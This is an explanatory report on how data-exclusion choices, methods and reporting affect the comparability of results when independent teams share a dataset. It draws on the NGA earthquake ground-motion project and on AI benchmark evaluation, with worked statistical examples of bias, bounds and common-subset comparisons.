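# Comparability of results when independent teams use the same dataset under agreed rules

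## What is shared, what is agreed and what is left to each team

Research groups sometimes agree to work from one dataset under one set of rules so that readers can compare their results. In one such project, run by the Pacific Earthquake Engineering Research Center at the University of California, Berkeley, five teams received the same worldwide database of earthquake recordings, and each had to derive equations that predict how strongly the ground shakes. All five had to predict the same measure of shaking over the same range of magnitudes and distances. Each team could leave out recordings it thought unsuitable, and Boore recounts in *Ground-Motion Prediction Equations (GMPEs) from a Global Dataset* that each justified its exclusions.

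This kind of equation, called a *ground-motion model*, predicts the shaking at a site from the earthquake's size, its distance from the site and the type of ground there. Other fields use the same arrangement. In a *many-analysts study*, an organiser gives many teams the same dataset and question to find out how much their answers differ. Organisations that test AI systems often use the same published set of questions. In all these cases, a reader comparing two teams' numbers wants to know whether the difference is meaningful.

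### Where teams can agree and where they can part ways

Two teams' results may still not be fully comparable when they use the same data, because data are only one of the things teams can agree on.

The bottom layer is the *common database*, one checked collection of data that every team receives. The next is the *target quantity*, the exact quantity that a result should estimate, including the population it refers to. To make "shaking in a magnitude 7 earthquake" a target quantity, one would have to specify which measure of shaking, at what distance, on what kind of ground, and whether aftershocks count. The population is easy to overlook. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two quantities, both called "accuracy", in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The first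 is an AI model's accuracy on the fixed questions of a benchmark (a published set of test questions with a scoring method), and the second is its accuracy on all potential questions similar to those. A single percentage may estimate both, but it is a less certain estimate of the second because the benchmark contains only a sample of those potential questions.

Before they start, all teams agree on *ground rules*, which set the target quantity, the range to cover, and how a team may leave out data. The rules can list the permitted exclusions, or they can let each team decide and require only that it give reasons, as in the earthquake project. An *exclusion choice* is a team's own decision to leave out part of the common database. Such a choice can change the target quantity without anybody announcing it. For example, a team that drops every aftershock has a result about mainshocks.

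The next layer is method. Two teams could keep the same recordings and still fit different equations to them, and the earthquake teams did choose different equations. The last layer is reporting, which covers the number a team publishes, its unit, and how much detail the team gives about what it did. Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues (2021), in *Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies*, advise organisers to collect each team's results and commented code, along with an explanation of how its conclusions follow. They also suggest asking every team for its answer in one standard metric, but warn that this may push teams towards methods that happen to produce that metric.

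Reports of AI tests often leave out details needed to compare results. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one setting a second team would need to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported any results. In 51.9% of the groups of results where several organisations had reported on the same metric, the scores differed by more than a 5% threshold, and a reader is unlikely to be able to find out why when settings are missing.

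Teams' choices can differ at several layers at once. The 2021 guidance by Aczel and colleagues describes two articles in the journal *Surgery* that used one dataset to ask whether using a retrieval bag in keyhole appendix removal reduces infections. One article reported that it does and the other that it does not. The two teams had included and excluded different patients, used different outcome measures and adjusted for different background variables. The case shows that reasonable analysts can reach opposite answers from the same records, but because the analyses differed in several ways, we cannot tell how much of the disagreement came from the exclusions.

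### Three senses of "comparable"

People use the word "comparable" for at least three different things.

Two results are comparable in the most basic sense if they estimate the same target quantity. For example, one team's prediction of the median shaking 10 km from a magnitude 7 earthquake on rock is comparable in this sense with another team's prediction for the same conditions, but not with a prediction for soft soil.

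A weaker sense of comparability requires only a common scale, and this is how measurement specialists define the term. JCGM's *metrological comparability of measurement results*, an entry in the international vocabulary of measurement, requires that results trace back to the same reference. Its example is the distance from the Earth to the Moon and the distance from Paris to London, which are comparable because both trace back to the metre, even though they are different quantities.

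Readers of a ranking usually need the third sense, in which the difference between two results is larger than the two teams' choices could have produced. If two laboratories often get scores four points apart when they test the same AI system, then a three-point lead between systems tested by different laboratories is no evidence that the leading system is better.

Measurement science has a formal check that bears on this. IUPAC's *metrological compatibility of measurement results* (2021), from the international chemistry union, calls two results for the same quantity compatible when

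$$|x_1 - x_2| < k\,u(x_1 - x_2),$$

where $u(x_1 - x_2)$ is the standard uncertainty of the difference and $k$ is a multiple chosen by whoever does the checking, often 2. If the two results have uncertainties $u_1$ and $u_2$ and their errors have correlation $r$, then

$$u^2(x_1 - x_2) = u_1^2 + u_2^2 - 2r\,u_1u_2.$$

The correlation between teams' errors matters a great deal when they share data. Suppose two teams report 40 and 46, each with an uncertainty of 3 (invented numbers). If their errors are uncorrelated, the uncertainty of the difference is about 4.2 and the limit at $k = 2$ is about 8.5, so a gap of 6 is within the limit. With a correlation of 0.8, the limit falls to about 3.8 and the same gap exceeds it. Teams that use a common database are likely to have correlated errors, because the chance selection of earthquakes or patients affects all their results, and this shared error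 cancels when one result is subtracted from another.

IUPAC gives two possible explanations for a failed check. Either someone measured wrongly, for instance by setting the uncertainty too low, or the quantity changed between the measurements. A fixed database does not change, so the remaining possibilities are a plain mistake, an uncertainty that omits the effect of the team's own choices, or two teams with different target quantities. The effect of those choices is easy to omit because the usual standard error formulas take them as given.

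The formal check and the third sense of "comparable" require opposite things of the gap between two teams' results. When the teams measure the same thing, the gap should ideally fall within the uncertainty, but when they measure different things, it is informative only if it is too large for the teams' choices to explain.

Either way, one needs to know the *team-to-team spread*, which is how far apart the teams' results for the same target quantity are. A common summary is the *interquartile range*, the width of the middle half of the results. If eight teams report 2, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15 and 40, the full range is 38 but the interquartile range is only 4, because it excludes the two extreme results. Some studies instead fix in advance how close two results must be to count as the same. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland,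 2026), in which analysts redid published analyses, allowed a difference of 0.05 on Cohen's d, a standard scale for the size of an effect. About a third of the new results fell that close to the original. More than half did when the margin was four times as wide, so whether "most teams agreed" depends heavily on the margin used.

### Agreement is not accuracy

A result is accurate when it is close to the true value, but teams can agree closely and all be wrong. If one instrument in an earthquake network reads 10% too high, every team that keeps its recordings from the common database will have that error in its data.

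Agreement between teams is some evidence that a result is right when the teams could have gone wrong separately. The 2021 guidance by Aczel and colleagues describes how, in 1857, the Royal Asiatic Society asked four scholars to independently translate an Assyrian inscription that none of them had seen. The translations matched almost perfectly, which was good evidence that scholars had deciphered the language correctly, since four people who were guessing would have guessed differently. Comparing results in this way protects teams with a common database against their own slips and odd choices of method, but not against faults in the database. Checking for those faults requires outside data, and Boore reports comparisons of the earthquake equations with European, Iranian and Italian recordings, most of which the teams had not used.

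If stricter rules forced all five teams to keep the same recordings and fit the same equation, the spread between the teams' results would almost disappear, but their predictions would be no more accurate.

### Shared measurements and shared questions

In the earthquake project, the shaking had already happened, and every team received the same recorded outcomes. Any differences between teams arose later, in selection and analysis.

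In a shared AI test, teams usually share a list of questions rather than existing measurements, and each team must run a system on those questions to produce its own measurements. Defense One (2026) describes a recent example, NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, a voluntary programme that supplies data models have not seen before, along with common metrics and scoring.

When teams share recorded outcomes, a second team can always restore whatever the first team excluded and see how the results change. When they share only questions, there is no measurement to restore for a question a team skipped, so someone has to run the test again, perhaps after the company has withdrawn that version of the model. The line between the two arrangements is not sharp. If one team saves the complete record of what the AI system did and gives it to the others, they also have recorded outcomes and can disagree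 only about which records to keep and how to mark and analyse them.

### What an AI evaluation consists of

A *test item* is one prompt or task in an evaluation dataset, such as a multiple-choice question or a faulty program to repair. The *harness* is the software, prompts, tools and limits a tester uses when presenting an item to the AI system. A *run* is one attempt by the system at one item. The *scorer* decides whether a run counts as a pass, and may be a person, a program or another AI model. A final score is some summary of these verdicts over all the items.

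Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by the developer of the Claude models, uses "task", "trial" and "grader" for what this report calls the item, the run and the scorer. It also explains that a test of an AI agent (a system that uses tools over many steps) measures the model and the harness working together. Two teams can therefore test the same model but measure different systems if their harnesses differ.

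Results can vary between runs even when the set-up is identical. Testers can reduce this variation by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Some variation remains even at zero, for example because of the way a provider batches requests, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. Testers therefore run each item several times and must decide how to combine the results. Anthropic calculates that a system that passes an item in 75% of runs has about a 42% chance of passing three times out of three. Its chance of passing at least once in three is about 98%. All three percentages describe the same behaviour, and each is a legitimate target quantity. The 42% is relevant to a product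 that must work every time, and the 98% to a user who needs one good answer out of several, so one team's 42% cannot be meaningfully compared with another team's 98%.

Scorers can also cause problems. In a flight-booking test, Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected solution, but the scorer marked this as a failure.

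### Why the rules leave room for judgement

Ground rules can't settle everything in advance, partly because real data have gaps and errors, and whether a gap matters depends on what a team means to do. Boore and Atkinson, one of the five earthquake teams, fitted an equation with no term for the depth of sediment under a site. A recording from a site of unknown depth was therefore complete for their purposes, while a team whose equation needed the depth would have to estimate it or drop the recording. Errors are harder to handle, because an unusually strong reading may come from a broken sensor or be the most valuable recording in the database. AI testers have the same problem with a test item that no system ever passes. Anthropic advises that with the best current models this usually means the item is broken, and gives the example of a task that asks for a script without saying where to save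 it, while the scorer looks in one particular place. This advice is sensible, but a team that automatically discarded every such item would eventually discard one that was only very hard.

Categories have borderline cases too. Even a rule as plain as "leave out aftershocks" needs somebody to interpret it, because there is no sharp test for whether a moderate earthquake is an aftershock of a large one that happened weeks earlier and some distance away. For AI tests, Anthropic considers an item good if two experts in the subject would independently reach the same pass-or-fail verdict, which implies that they would not on a poor item.

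The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that scoring should always be the same for all the results being compared, but it does not say this of the prompts and settings used to produce the answers. A team that wants to know the most a model can do should adapt the prompt to that model, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about its abilities, while a team that wants to know how a particular prompt performs on different models should keep it fixed. Both teams would be following the guidance, but their scores could differ a good deal.

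Organisers can leave teams fewer choices by asking a narrower question. The 2021 guidance by Aczel and colleagues gives the example "Is happiness age-dependent?", which becomes much more definite once someone defines what counts as young and as happy. The organisers then learn less, however, about how far the answer depends on such definitions. In AI testing, the rules are still new. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

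A compromise is to let each team select its own data but also ask it for a result on a *common subset*, meaning the data that every team kept or that the rules require every team to report on. If the team changes nothing else between the two analyses, the difference between its results shows how much its selection affected its answer.

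## How leaving out data changes a result

A team's result depends on which data it keeps and what it does with them. If $S$ stands for the subset a team keeps and $m$ for its method, the result is $m(S)$, and the gap between teams A and B has two parts:

$$m_A(S_A) - m_B(S_B) = [m_A(S_A) - m_A(S_B)] + [m_A(S_B) - m_B(S_B)].$$

The first bracket compares one method on two subsets, so it measures the effect of selection. The second compares two methods on one subset. Published results normally give only the two terms on the left, and nobody can separate the parts until someone applies A's method to B's data. (Applying B's method to A's data gives another split, and the two need not match, because the same exclusion may change one method's result more than the other's.)

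How much leaving out data changes a result depends largely on why a team left it out. A team may exclude data for reasons unrelated to the outcome, because of a feature known beforehand, such as distance or topic, or because of the outcome itself.

### Exclusions unrelated to the outcome

Suppose an AI system passes 800 of the 1,000 items in a test, and a disk fault then destroys 100 of the records at random. About 80 of the lost records should be passes, which leaves 720 passes out of 900, still 80%. The actual number of lost passes will be a little above or below 80, so the score will move slightly, but it is no more likely to rise than to fall.

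Derrick, Toher and White (2017), in *How to compare the means of two samples that include paired observations*, give a standard error for the difference between two averages when the samples share some members. If both teams have the same value for every shared item, the squared standard error is

$$\text{variance} = s^2\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2} - \frac{2\,n_{12}}{n_1 n_2}\right),$$

where the teams keep $n_1$ and $n_2$ items, $n_{12}$ is the number they both keep, and $s^2$ is the variance of single items. For items marked pass or fail, $s^2$ is $p(1-p)$ with $p$ the pass rate, which is 0.16 here. Comparing the full 1,000 items with a random 900 of them gives $0.16 \times (1/900 - 1/1000)$, and the square root of that is about 0.4 percentage points. This is one standard deviation, so the random loss of 100 records will usually move the score by less than a point.

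If two teams each drop a random 100 items from a 1,000-item dataset, they will share about 810 items, and the standard deviation of the gap between their scores will be about 0.6 points. If their 900-item sets had no items in common, it would be 1.9 points.

The formula applies to simple averages over independent items when both teams have the same value for each shared item. That is a reasonable assumption for earthquake recordings but not for an AI test that each team runs for itself. For such a test, the last term is multiplied by $r$, the correlation between the two teams' values for the shared items. With $r = 0.7$, the gap between the averages of two teams that both keep all 1,000 items still has a standard deviation of about one point.

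The most important assumption is that the reason for dropping an item is unrelated to its value. Statistical offices face the same restriction when successive surveys, such as those of retail sales, reuse part of an earlier sample. Wood (2008), in *On the Covariance Between Related Horvitz-Thompson Estimators*, derives general formulas for such surveys, and they are exact only if the choice of the second sample does not depend on the answers in the first.

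In a small dataset, even random losses can change whether a result is statistically significant. Derrick and colleagues describe a hypothetical study of whether a horror film before bed disturbs sleep more than a cheerful one, in which eight people watch both films and sixteen watch only one. With all the measurements, the p-value (the chance of a difference at least this large if the films had the same effect) is 0.026, below the usual threshold of 0.05. It rises to 0.111, which is not significant, if the analysis includes only the eight people who watched both.

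### Exclusions based on a predictor

A team may instead drop data based on something it could know without looking at the outcome, such as a recording station's distance from the earthquake or a test item's topic. This changes the population that an average describes. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 items are about chemistry, where the system passes 90%, and 400 are about law, where it passes 65%. A team that drops 100 law items at random should be left with 540 chemistry passes and 195 law passes, or 81.7% of 900. The score rises only because law now makes up less of the test. Anyone who knows the agreed mix can correct for this by weighting the two topic scores 60 to 40, which gives the original 80%. This correction would be impossible if the team had dropped every law item, because there would be no law score to weight.

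Teams that fit an equation are in a better position, because an equation predicts the outcome separately for each value of the predictor. *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses* (Hughes, Heron and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with an imagined study of cannabis use at 15 and depression at 21. Teenagers who use cannabis may be less willing to answer a question about it, so an analysis of those who answered would contain too few users. It would still give an unbiased estimate of how depression varies with cannabis use, as long as the chance of answering does not depend on later depression once the equation takes the other variables into account. *Improving upon the efficiency of complete case analysis when covariates are MNAR* (Bartlett, Carpenter and colleagues, 2014) gives the same condition. Filling in the missing answers from the observed ones can do worse here than leaving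 the people out, because the usual software relies on the assumption that the observed data explain why answers are missing.

For this to work, the equation has to include whatever determined the exclusions. In one version of the cannabis example, the mother's substance use affects both the child's depression and the chance that the cannabis answer is missing. The estimate is biased unless the equation includes her substance use.

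The equation must also have the right form. Suppose the true relation is $y = x^2$, with no measurement error, and two teams both fit a straight line. One team keeps data spread evenly from $x = 0$ to $x = 10$ and gets a slope of 10. The other drops everything above 5 and gets a slope of 5. At $x = 4$, where both have plenty of data, the first team predicts 23.3 and the second 15.8, while the true value is 16. If both teams had fitted a quadratic, they would have agreed exactly. Nobody knows the true form in most real problems, so excluding data by distance or size is rarely completely harmless.

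### Exclusions based on the outcome

Exclusions that depend on the outcome push a result in one direction. In the earlier example, the system passed 800 of 1,000 items. If only 40 of the 100 dropped items were passes, its score would rise from 80% to 84.4% (760 out of 900). This shift of 4.4 points is about ten times the standard deviation of the score when 100 items are dropped at random.

Leaving out data can raise a score without anyone intending it. A team that checks items for faults only when the system gets them wrong will remove the faulty items among those, but keep any that the system got right because of a fault. The score will be too high even if each removal is correct.

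Leaving out data can reverse a ranking. Suppose system X passes 800 of 1,000 items and its team reports 80%. System Y passes 790, but its team drops 100 items, of which Y had passed 30. Y's team reports 760 out of 900, or 84.4%, so Y appears more than four points better although it passed ten fewer of the 1,000 items. Dropping only 13 items that Y failed would have been enough to put Y ahead, with 790 out of 987, or 80.04%.

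More data do not cure this. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, splits the error of an average from partial data into three factors that measure the quality of the data, their quantity and the difficulty of the problem:

$$\text{kept average} - \text{full average} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma.$$

Here $f$ is the share of data kept, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the values in the full data, and $\rho$ is the correlation between whether an item is kept and its value. In the example, $f$ is 0.9 and $\sigma$ is 0.4, so the last two factors multiply to 0.133. Dropping 60 failures and 40 passes corresponds to $\rho = 0.33$, which gives the 4.4 points. If the test had 100,000 items and a team dropped a tenth of them, random dropping would move the score by only about 0.04 points, but a correlation of 0.33 would still move it by 4.4 points.

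Data can also be missing for reasons tied to the outcome. Lee (2005), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, studied the Job Corps, a large US job training programme tested in a randomised experiment. Only people with jobs have wages, and the training may affect who gets a job. If it brings people into low-paid work who would otherwise be without a job, the average wage of employed trainees can fall without anybody earning less. The employed trainees may therefore differ from the employed members of the control group, even though random assignment made the full groups alike at the start.

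Fitting a regression does not generally prevent the bias caused by excluding data based on the outcome. According to Hughes and colleagues, linear regression then gives a biased estimate unless there is no real association. They describe an exception for logistic regression, which compares the odds of yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose 40 of 100 people exposed to a hazard fall ill, as do 20 of 100 unexposed people. The odds are 40 to 60 and 20 to 80, a ratio of 2.67. If half the healthy people in each group drop out, the odds become 40 to 30 and 20 to 40, and the ratio is still 2.67. But the illness rate among the remaining exposed people is 57%, up from 40%, so the exception does not help anyone who wants the rate itself, as readers of an AI test score usually do.

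### How far a result could move

A reader who does not know why a team dropped data can still work out the limits of what it could have done to the score. Let $p$ be the pass rate on all items and $d$ the share dropped. The score is lowest if every dropped item was a pass and highest if every one was a failure, so it must lie between

$$\frac{p-d}{1-d} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{p}{1-d},$$

cut off at 0 and 1, since a team cannot drop more passes or failures than there are. For $p = 0.8$ and $d = 0.1$, the limits are 77.8% and 88.9%.

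| Passes among the 100 dropped items | Score on the other 900 | Correlation between keeping an item and a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 77.8% | −0.17 |
| 80 | 80.0% | 0 |
| 40 | 84.4% | 0.33 |
| 0 | 88.9% | 0.67 |

Readers usually have the reported rate, $q$, and want the rate on all items. If a fraction $d$ of the items was dropped, that rate must lie between $q(1-d)$ and $q(1-d)+d$. For system Y, these limits are 76% and 86%. System X's 80% is inside that range, so readers can't tell from the two published scores and the number of dropped items which system passed more of the test.

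Economists have long used this approach. Manski and Horowitz (1995), in *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*, showed that analysts can often put limits on a quantity when some of their data are wrong, even if the data cannot justify a single estimate. *When and how should multiple imputation be used for handling missing data* describes a rough equivalent for patients who drop out of medical trials. The analyst first assumes that all the missing patients in one group did well and all those in the other did badly, and can then reverse the assumption.

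The same guide gives a rule of thumb that analysts may ignore missing data below about 5%, provided it is implausible that particular kinds of patient, such as the very sick, are the ones missing. That condition is essential because dropping 5% of the items in the AI example could raise an 80% score to 84.2% if all of them were failures.

Dropping one item out of 1,000 changes a pass rate by at most a tenth of a percentage point, but other kinds of result can depend on far less data. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) searched the data from published economics studies for the smallest set of observations whose removal would overturn a finding. In a Mexican study of microcredit (small loans to poor households), removing one observation out of 16,500 was enough to change the sign of the estimated average effect on household profit.

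Trying every subset is impractical because there are about a billion ways to drop four observations out of 400, which would take over 33 years at one second each. Broderick and colleagues instead calculate how the result responds when each observation is given slightly less weight, rank the observations by this influence and add up the largest influences. In the 1,000-item test, every failure has an influence of 0.08 points, so their method predicts that dropping 100 failures raises the score from 80% to 88%, close to the exact 88.9%. Rerunning the analysis once without the chosen observations then gives the actual change.

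Standard errors did not reveal this fragility. Broderick and colleagues found that it arises when an effect is small compared with the noise in individual observations, and that it can occur even in a large dataset with a correct model and no extreme outliers. Some of the results they examined held after 5% or even 10% of the data was removed. They do not recommend discarding fragile results, but they would be less confident of finding the same effect in a slightly different population.

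### Trying every defensible combination

A search for the most damaging subset will include many subsets that no sensible team would choose. In a *multiverse analysis*, the analyst lists every decision and only its defensible options, computes the result for every combination and reports all the results. *Visualizing vastness* (2026) notes that the approach is also called "specification curve analysis" and "vibration of effects".

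Eight yes-or-no exclusions, such as whether to drop aftershocks, give $2^8 = 256$ combinations. To find out which exclusions matter, an analyst can compare the 128 results that apply each one with the 128 that do not. Two more exclusions would raise the total to 1,024. Running every combination is usually feasible for averages, but not always for models that take hours to fit.

The main weakness is that someone must decide which exclusions are defensible. Suppose that seven of the eight exclusions leave the ranking of two systems unchanged and the eighth reverses it. An analyst who considers the eighth defensible will correctly report that the ranking holds in half of 256 analyses, while a colleague who rejects that exclusion will correctly report that the ranking holds in all 128. The share of combinations that favour a conclusion depends on this choice, so it is not the probability that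 the conclusion is true.

Analysts can make this judgement more systematically. *The Systematic Multiverse Analysis Registration Tool for defining multiverse analyses* (2025) presents a tool for recording each analysis decision and its options. *Protecting against researcher bias in secondary data analysis* suggests drawing a diagram of what causes what before choosing which background variables to adjust for. The diagram could also show that a proposed exclusion depends on the outcome, but it cannot settle a disagreement between analysts who draw different diagrams.

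A many-analysts study leaves the judgement to the analysts. Aczel and colleagues (2026) point out that this draws on several experts' views and keeps the number of results from becoming very large. However, it covers only the analysis paths that the recruited analysts happen to take, which was about five for most datasets in that study.

### What a common subset repairs

When every team also reports a result on a common subset $C$, the gap between two teams separates into selection and method:

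$$m_A(S_A) - m_B(S_B) = [m_A(S_A) - m_A(C)] + [m_A(C) - m_B(C)] + [m_B(C) - m_B(S_B)].$$

The outer brackets give the effect of each team's own data selection, and the middle one gives the difference between the methods on identical data. This only works if teams that fit equations refit them to the common data $C$, because an equation fitted to a team's original selection still reflects that selection when it is checked against $C$.

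A common subset can also reduce chance variation. *Linearization versus bootstrap for variance estimation of the change between Gini indexes* examines this for changes in the Gini index, a measure of income inequality, between two overlapping samples. An estimate based only on the shared members came close to the best possible, while one that used everybody did poorly in every scenario tried. The common subset will not always do better, because dropping the unshared data also loses information. For simple averages from two equally large samples that share a fraction $c$ of their members, the formula from Derrick and colleagues implies that the common subset has the smaller variance when the correlation $r$ exceeds $1/(1+c)$. With 90% overlap, this threshold is about 0.53.

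Comparing systems X and Y only on the items that both teams kept does not remove every effect of leaving out data. Suppose X passed 35 of the 100 items that Y's team dropped. On the 900 items that both teams kept, X scores 85.0% and Y 84.4%, so the comparison is fair again and X is rightly ahead. But both scores are about five points higher than on the full test, because the common subset lacks many hard items. If X had the same total score but had passed 60 of the dropped items, it would score only 82.2% on the common subset, and Y would lead on identical items even though X passed more of the whole test. Y's team would have influenced the ranking by choosing which items to drop.

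The subset of data that every team kept also shrinks as more teams join. If five teams each drop a random 10%, only about 59% of the data remain common to all five.

Organisers can keep the subset from shrinking, and prevent any team from influencing it, by choosing a required subset at random before anyone has seen the outcomes. Every team must then report a result that includes some data it considers faulty, alongside the result it believes.

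## Five earthquake models from one database

The earthquake project's rules did not require the teams to report on a common subset, and the teams' selections differed greatly in size. *An Overview of the NGA Project* (Power, Chiou and colleagues, 2008) describes how the Pacific Earthquake Engineering Research Center ran the project with the US Geological Survey and the Southern California Earthquake Center. NGA stands for "Next Generation Attenuation", and attenuation is the weakening of shaking with distance. The project ran from 2003 to 2008.

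### What a ground-motion model is for

An engineer who designs a bridge near a fault needs to know how strongly the ground may shake in an earthquake that has not happened yet. Usually nobody has recorded an earthquake of the right size at the right distance on the right kind of ground, so the engineer uses an equation fitted to recordings from elsewhere. Boore and Atkinson, in *Ground-Motion Prediction Equations for the Average Horizontal Component of PGA, PGV*, write theirs as

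$$\ln Y = F_M + F_D + F_S + \varepsilon\sigma,$$

where $Y$ is the strength of shaking, $F_M$ depends on the magnitude and type of earthquake, $F_D$ mainly on distance, and $F_S$ mainly on the ground under the site. Individual recordings scatter around the prediction, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that scatter. Setting $\varepsilon$ to 0 gives the median, which half of all recordings in the same conditions should exceed. Setting it to 1 gives shaking one standard deviation stronger.

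Because the equation predicts a logarithm, an error in its prediction multiplies or divides the median by some factor. If $\sigma$ is 0.6 (an invented but plausible value), about two thirds of recordings should fall between 0.55 and 1.8 times the median.

A full model has a separate set of coefficients for each *period*, the time a structure takes to sway back and forth once. Tall buildings have longer periods than low, stiff ones, and the same earthquake can produce strong shaking at one period and weak shaking at another.

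The US Geological Survey used the new models in its national hazard maps in the year the project ended, according to *Model Validation of Recent Ground Motion Prediction Relations for Shallow Crustal Earthquakes* (Kaklamanos and Baise, 2010).

### Why the organisers wanted one database

Every team received the same data because the developers of earlier models had unintentionally selected data differently. This caused some of the differences between those models and made it hard to compare them fairly.

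The models of the 1990s covered different ranges of magnitude and distance, and Kaklamanos and Baise list the limits of several. The 1997 model by Boore and colleagues covered magnitudes 5.5 to 7.5 at distances up to 80 km. Campbell's model of the same year started at magnitude 5 and stopped at 60 km, and a third, by Sadigh and colleagues, started at magnitude 4 and stopped at 100 km. The three also measured distance from the fault in different ways. If two of these models gave different predictions for a magnitude 6 earthquake 50 km away, a user could not tell whether the developers disagreed about how earthquakes behave or had fitted their models to different recordings.

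For most of the quantities that Boore and Atkinson model, the joint effort also gave them about 14 times as much data as Boore's 1997 team had.

### The database and the ground rules

The database held 3,551 recordings from 173 shallow earthquakes in tectonically active regions around the world. About half the recordings came from Taiwan's magnitude 7.6 Chi-Chi earthquake of September 1999 and its aftershocks. For each recording, the database gave the strength of shaking at many periods, along with details of the earthquake and the site.

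One of those details is the average speed of shear waves in the top 30 m of ground ($V_{S30}$), which is low in soft soil and high in rock. Boore and Atkinson (2007) note in *Boore-Atkinson NGA Ground Motion Relations for the Geometric Mean Horizontal Component* that only about 30% of the stations had a value based on a local measurement. The others had estimates, many inferred from surface geology. Every team that used these estimates had the same errors in its data.

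The teams used slightly different versions of the file. Boore and Atkinson used a corrected version, while Abrahamson and Silva and apparently several others used the one before it. The correction changed how the file combined the two horizontal directions of shaking at each station. Boore and Atkinson compared the values in the two versions and expected little or no effect on the final equations. They noted that the best test would be to fit the equations to both versions, but they did not do this.

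Under the ground rules, each model had to predict the strength of shaking as an average of the two horizontal directions that does not depend on which way the instrument faces. According to Boore, the models had to cover periods from 0.01 to 10 seconds, distances from 0 to 200 km and magnitudes from 5 to 8.5, or 5 to 8 for reverse faults, where one side rides up over the other. Each team also had to model the scatter.

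These ranges went well beyond the data. Abrahamson and Silva explain in *Summary of the Abrahamson & Silva NGA Ground-Motion Relations* that developers used to state only the range their data covered, and that users often ignored the limits because they had to calculate the shaking for every relevant earthquake. The organisers decided that the developers were better placed to extrapolate than the users, and gave the developers computer simulations as a guide. Abrahamson and Silva had 2,754 recordings overall but only 987 at a period of 5 seconds. Boore and Atkinson's data for earthquakes of about magnitude 5 at 10 seconds all came from one earthquake, at Yountville, California, in 2000.

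Even so, the five models did not all cover the required range. Boore and Atkinson recommended theirs only up to magnitude 8, and Idriss's applied only to rock. Kaklamanos and Baise worked out the range in which all five are valid. For strike-slip faults (where the two sides slide past each other horizontally) and reverse faults, it covers magnitudes 5 to 8, distances within 200 km, and sites with a $V_{S30}$ between 450 and 1,300 metres per second.

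The rules also required the equations to rest on the common database, but outside data still influenced the results. Boore and Atkinson found too few distant recordings in the database to estimate how quickly shaking fades beyond about 80 km, particularly for moderate earthquakes. They therefore estimated one coefficient separately, using many more recordings of four Californian earthquakes. For the small Yorba Linda earthquake, they had 207 stations instead of the 12 in the database. They kept this coefficient fixed while fitting the rest of the equation to the common data, which complied with the rule. Abrahamson and Silva also used outside recordings of three small Californian earthquakes to model shaking beyond 100 km.

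### What each team left out

In their papers, three of the teams list every earthquake they used. Kaklamanos and Baise describe the main choices made by the other two teams (Chiou and Youngs, and Idriss) but do not give totals.

| Team | Aftershocks | Other main exclusions | Recordings | Earthquakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrahamson and Silva | Kept, with a term of their own | Beyond 200 km in the western US and 100 km elsewhere | 2,754 | 135 |
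| Boore and Atkinson | Left out | Beyond 400 km; earthquakes with only one recording | 1,574 | 58 |
| Campbell and Bozorgnia | Left out, except "triggered" earthquakes | Small earthquakes with few recordings | 1,561 | 64 |
| Chiou and Youngs | Kept, with a term of their own | Beyond 70 km | – | – |
| Idriss | Kept, with no term of their own | All soil sites | – | – |

Many exclusions were uncontroversial. The first three teams all dropped recordings from instruments in places such as basements, where the structure affects the shaking, and recordings with only one horizontal direction. Other exclusions required more judgement. Campbell and Bozorgnia (2008), in *NGA Ground Motion Model for the Geometric Mean Horizontal Component of PGA*, excluded one group of recordings from a Turkish earthquake based on the outcome, because the recordings' pattern across periods looked unreliable. Boore and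 Atkinson gave every recording a code showing whether they used it and, if not, why. Some of the reasons have question marks, such as "duplicate record?".

Abrahamson and Silva's dataset is far larger than the others almost entirely because it includes aftershocks. Their list shows 41 aftershocks, which supplied about 1,190 recordings. Without these they would have had about 1,560, almost the same number as the two teams that left aftershocks out. Five of the dataset's 135 earthquakes, all aftershocks of the Chi-Chi earthquake, supplied 940 recordings (195, 189, 202, 166 and 188), or 34% of the total.

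Boore and Atkinson's total differs from Campbell and Bozorgnia's by only 13 recordings, but their selections are less alike than that suggests. The two lists share 51 earthquakes, while seven appear only in Boore and Atkinson's and 13 only in Campbell and Bozorgnia's. Nine of those 13 had a single recording each, so Boore and Atkinson's rule against such earthquakes would have removed them. Campbell and Bozorgnia required at least three recordings for an earthquake between magnitude 5 and 6, but only one for a large earthquake. A single recording provides little information about an earthquake's average shaking, but large earthquakes are so rare that discarding one loses scarce data. Boore and Atkinson kept ten earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more, and Campbell and Bozorgnia kept 13.

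Teams that kept the same earthquake did not necessarily keep the same recordings of it. The table gives the number of recordings each of the three teams used (for Boore and Atkinson, at a period of 0.2 seconds).

| Earthquake | Abrahamson and Silva | Boore and Atkinson | Campbell and Bozorgnia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-Chi main earthquake, Taiwan, 1999 | 318 | 380 | 381 |
| Kobe, Japan, 1995 | 20 | 12 | 22 |
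| Kocaeli, Turkey, 1999 | 17 | 26 | 22 |
| Nenana Mountain, Alaska, 2002 | 5 | 33 | 5 |
| Denali, Alaska, 2002 | 9 | 23 | 9 |

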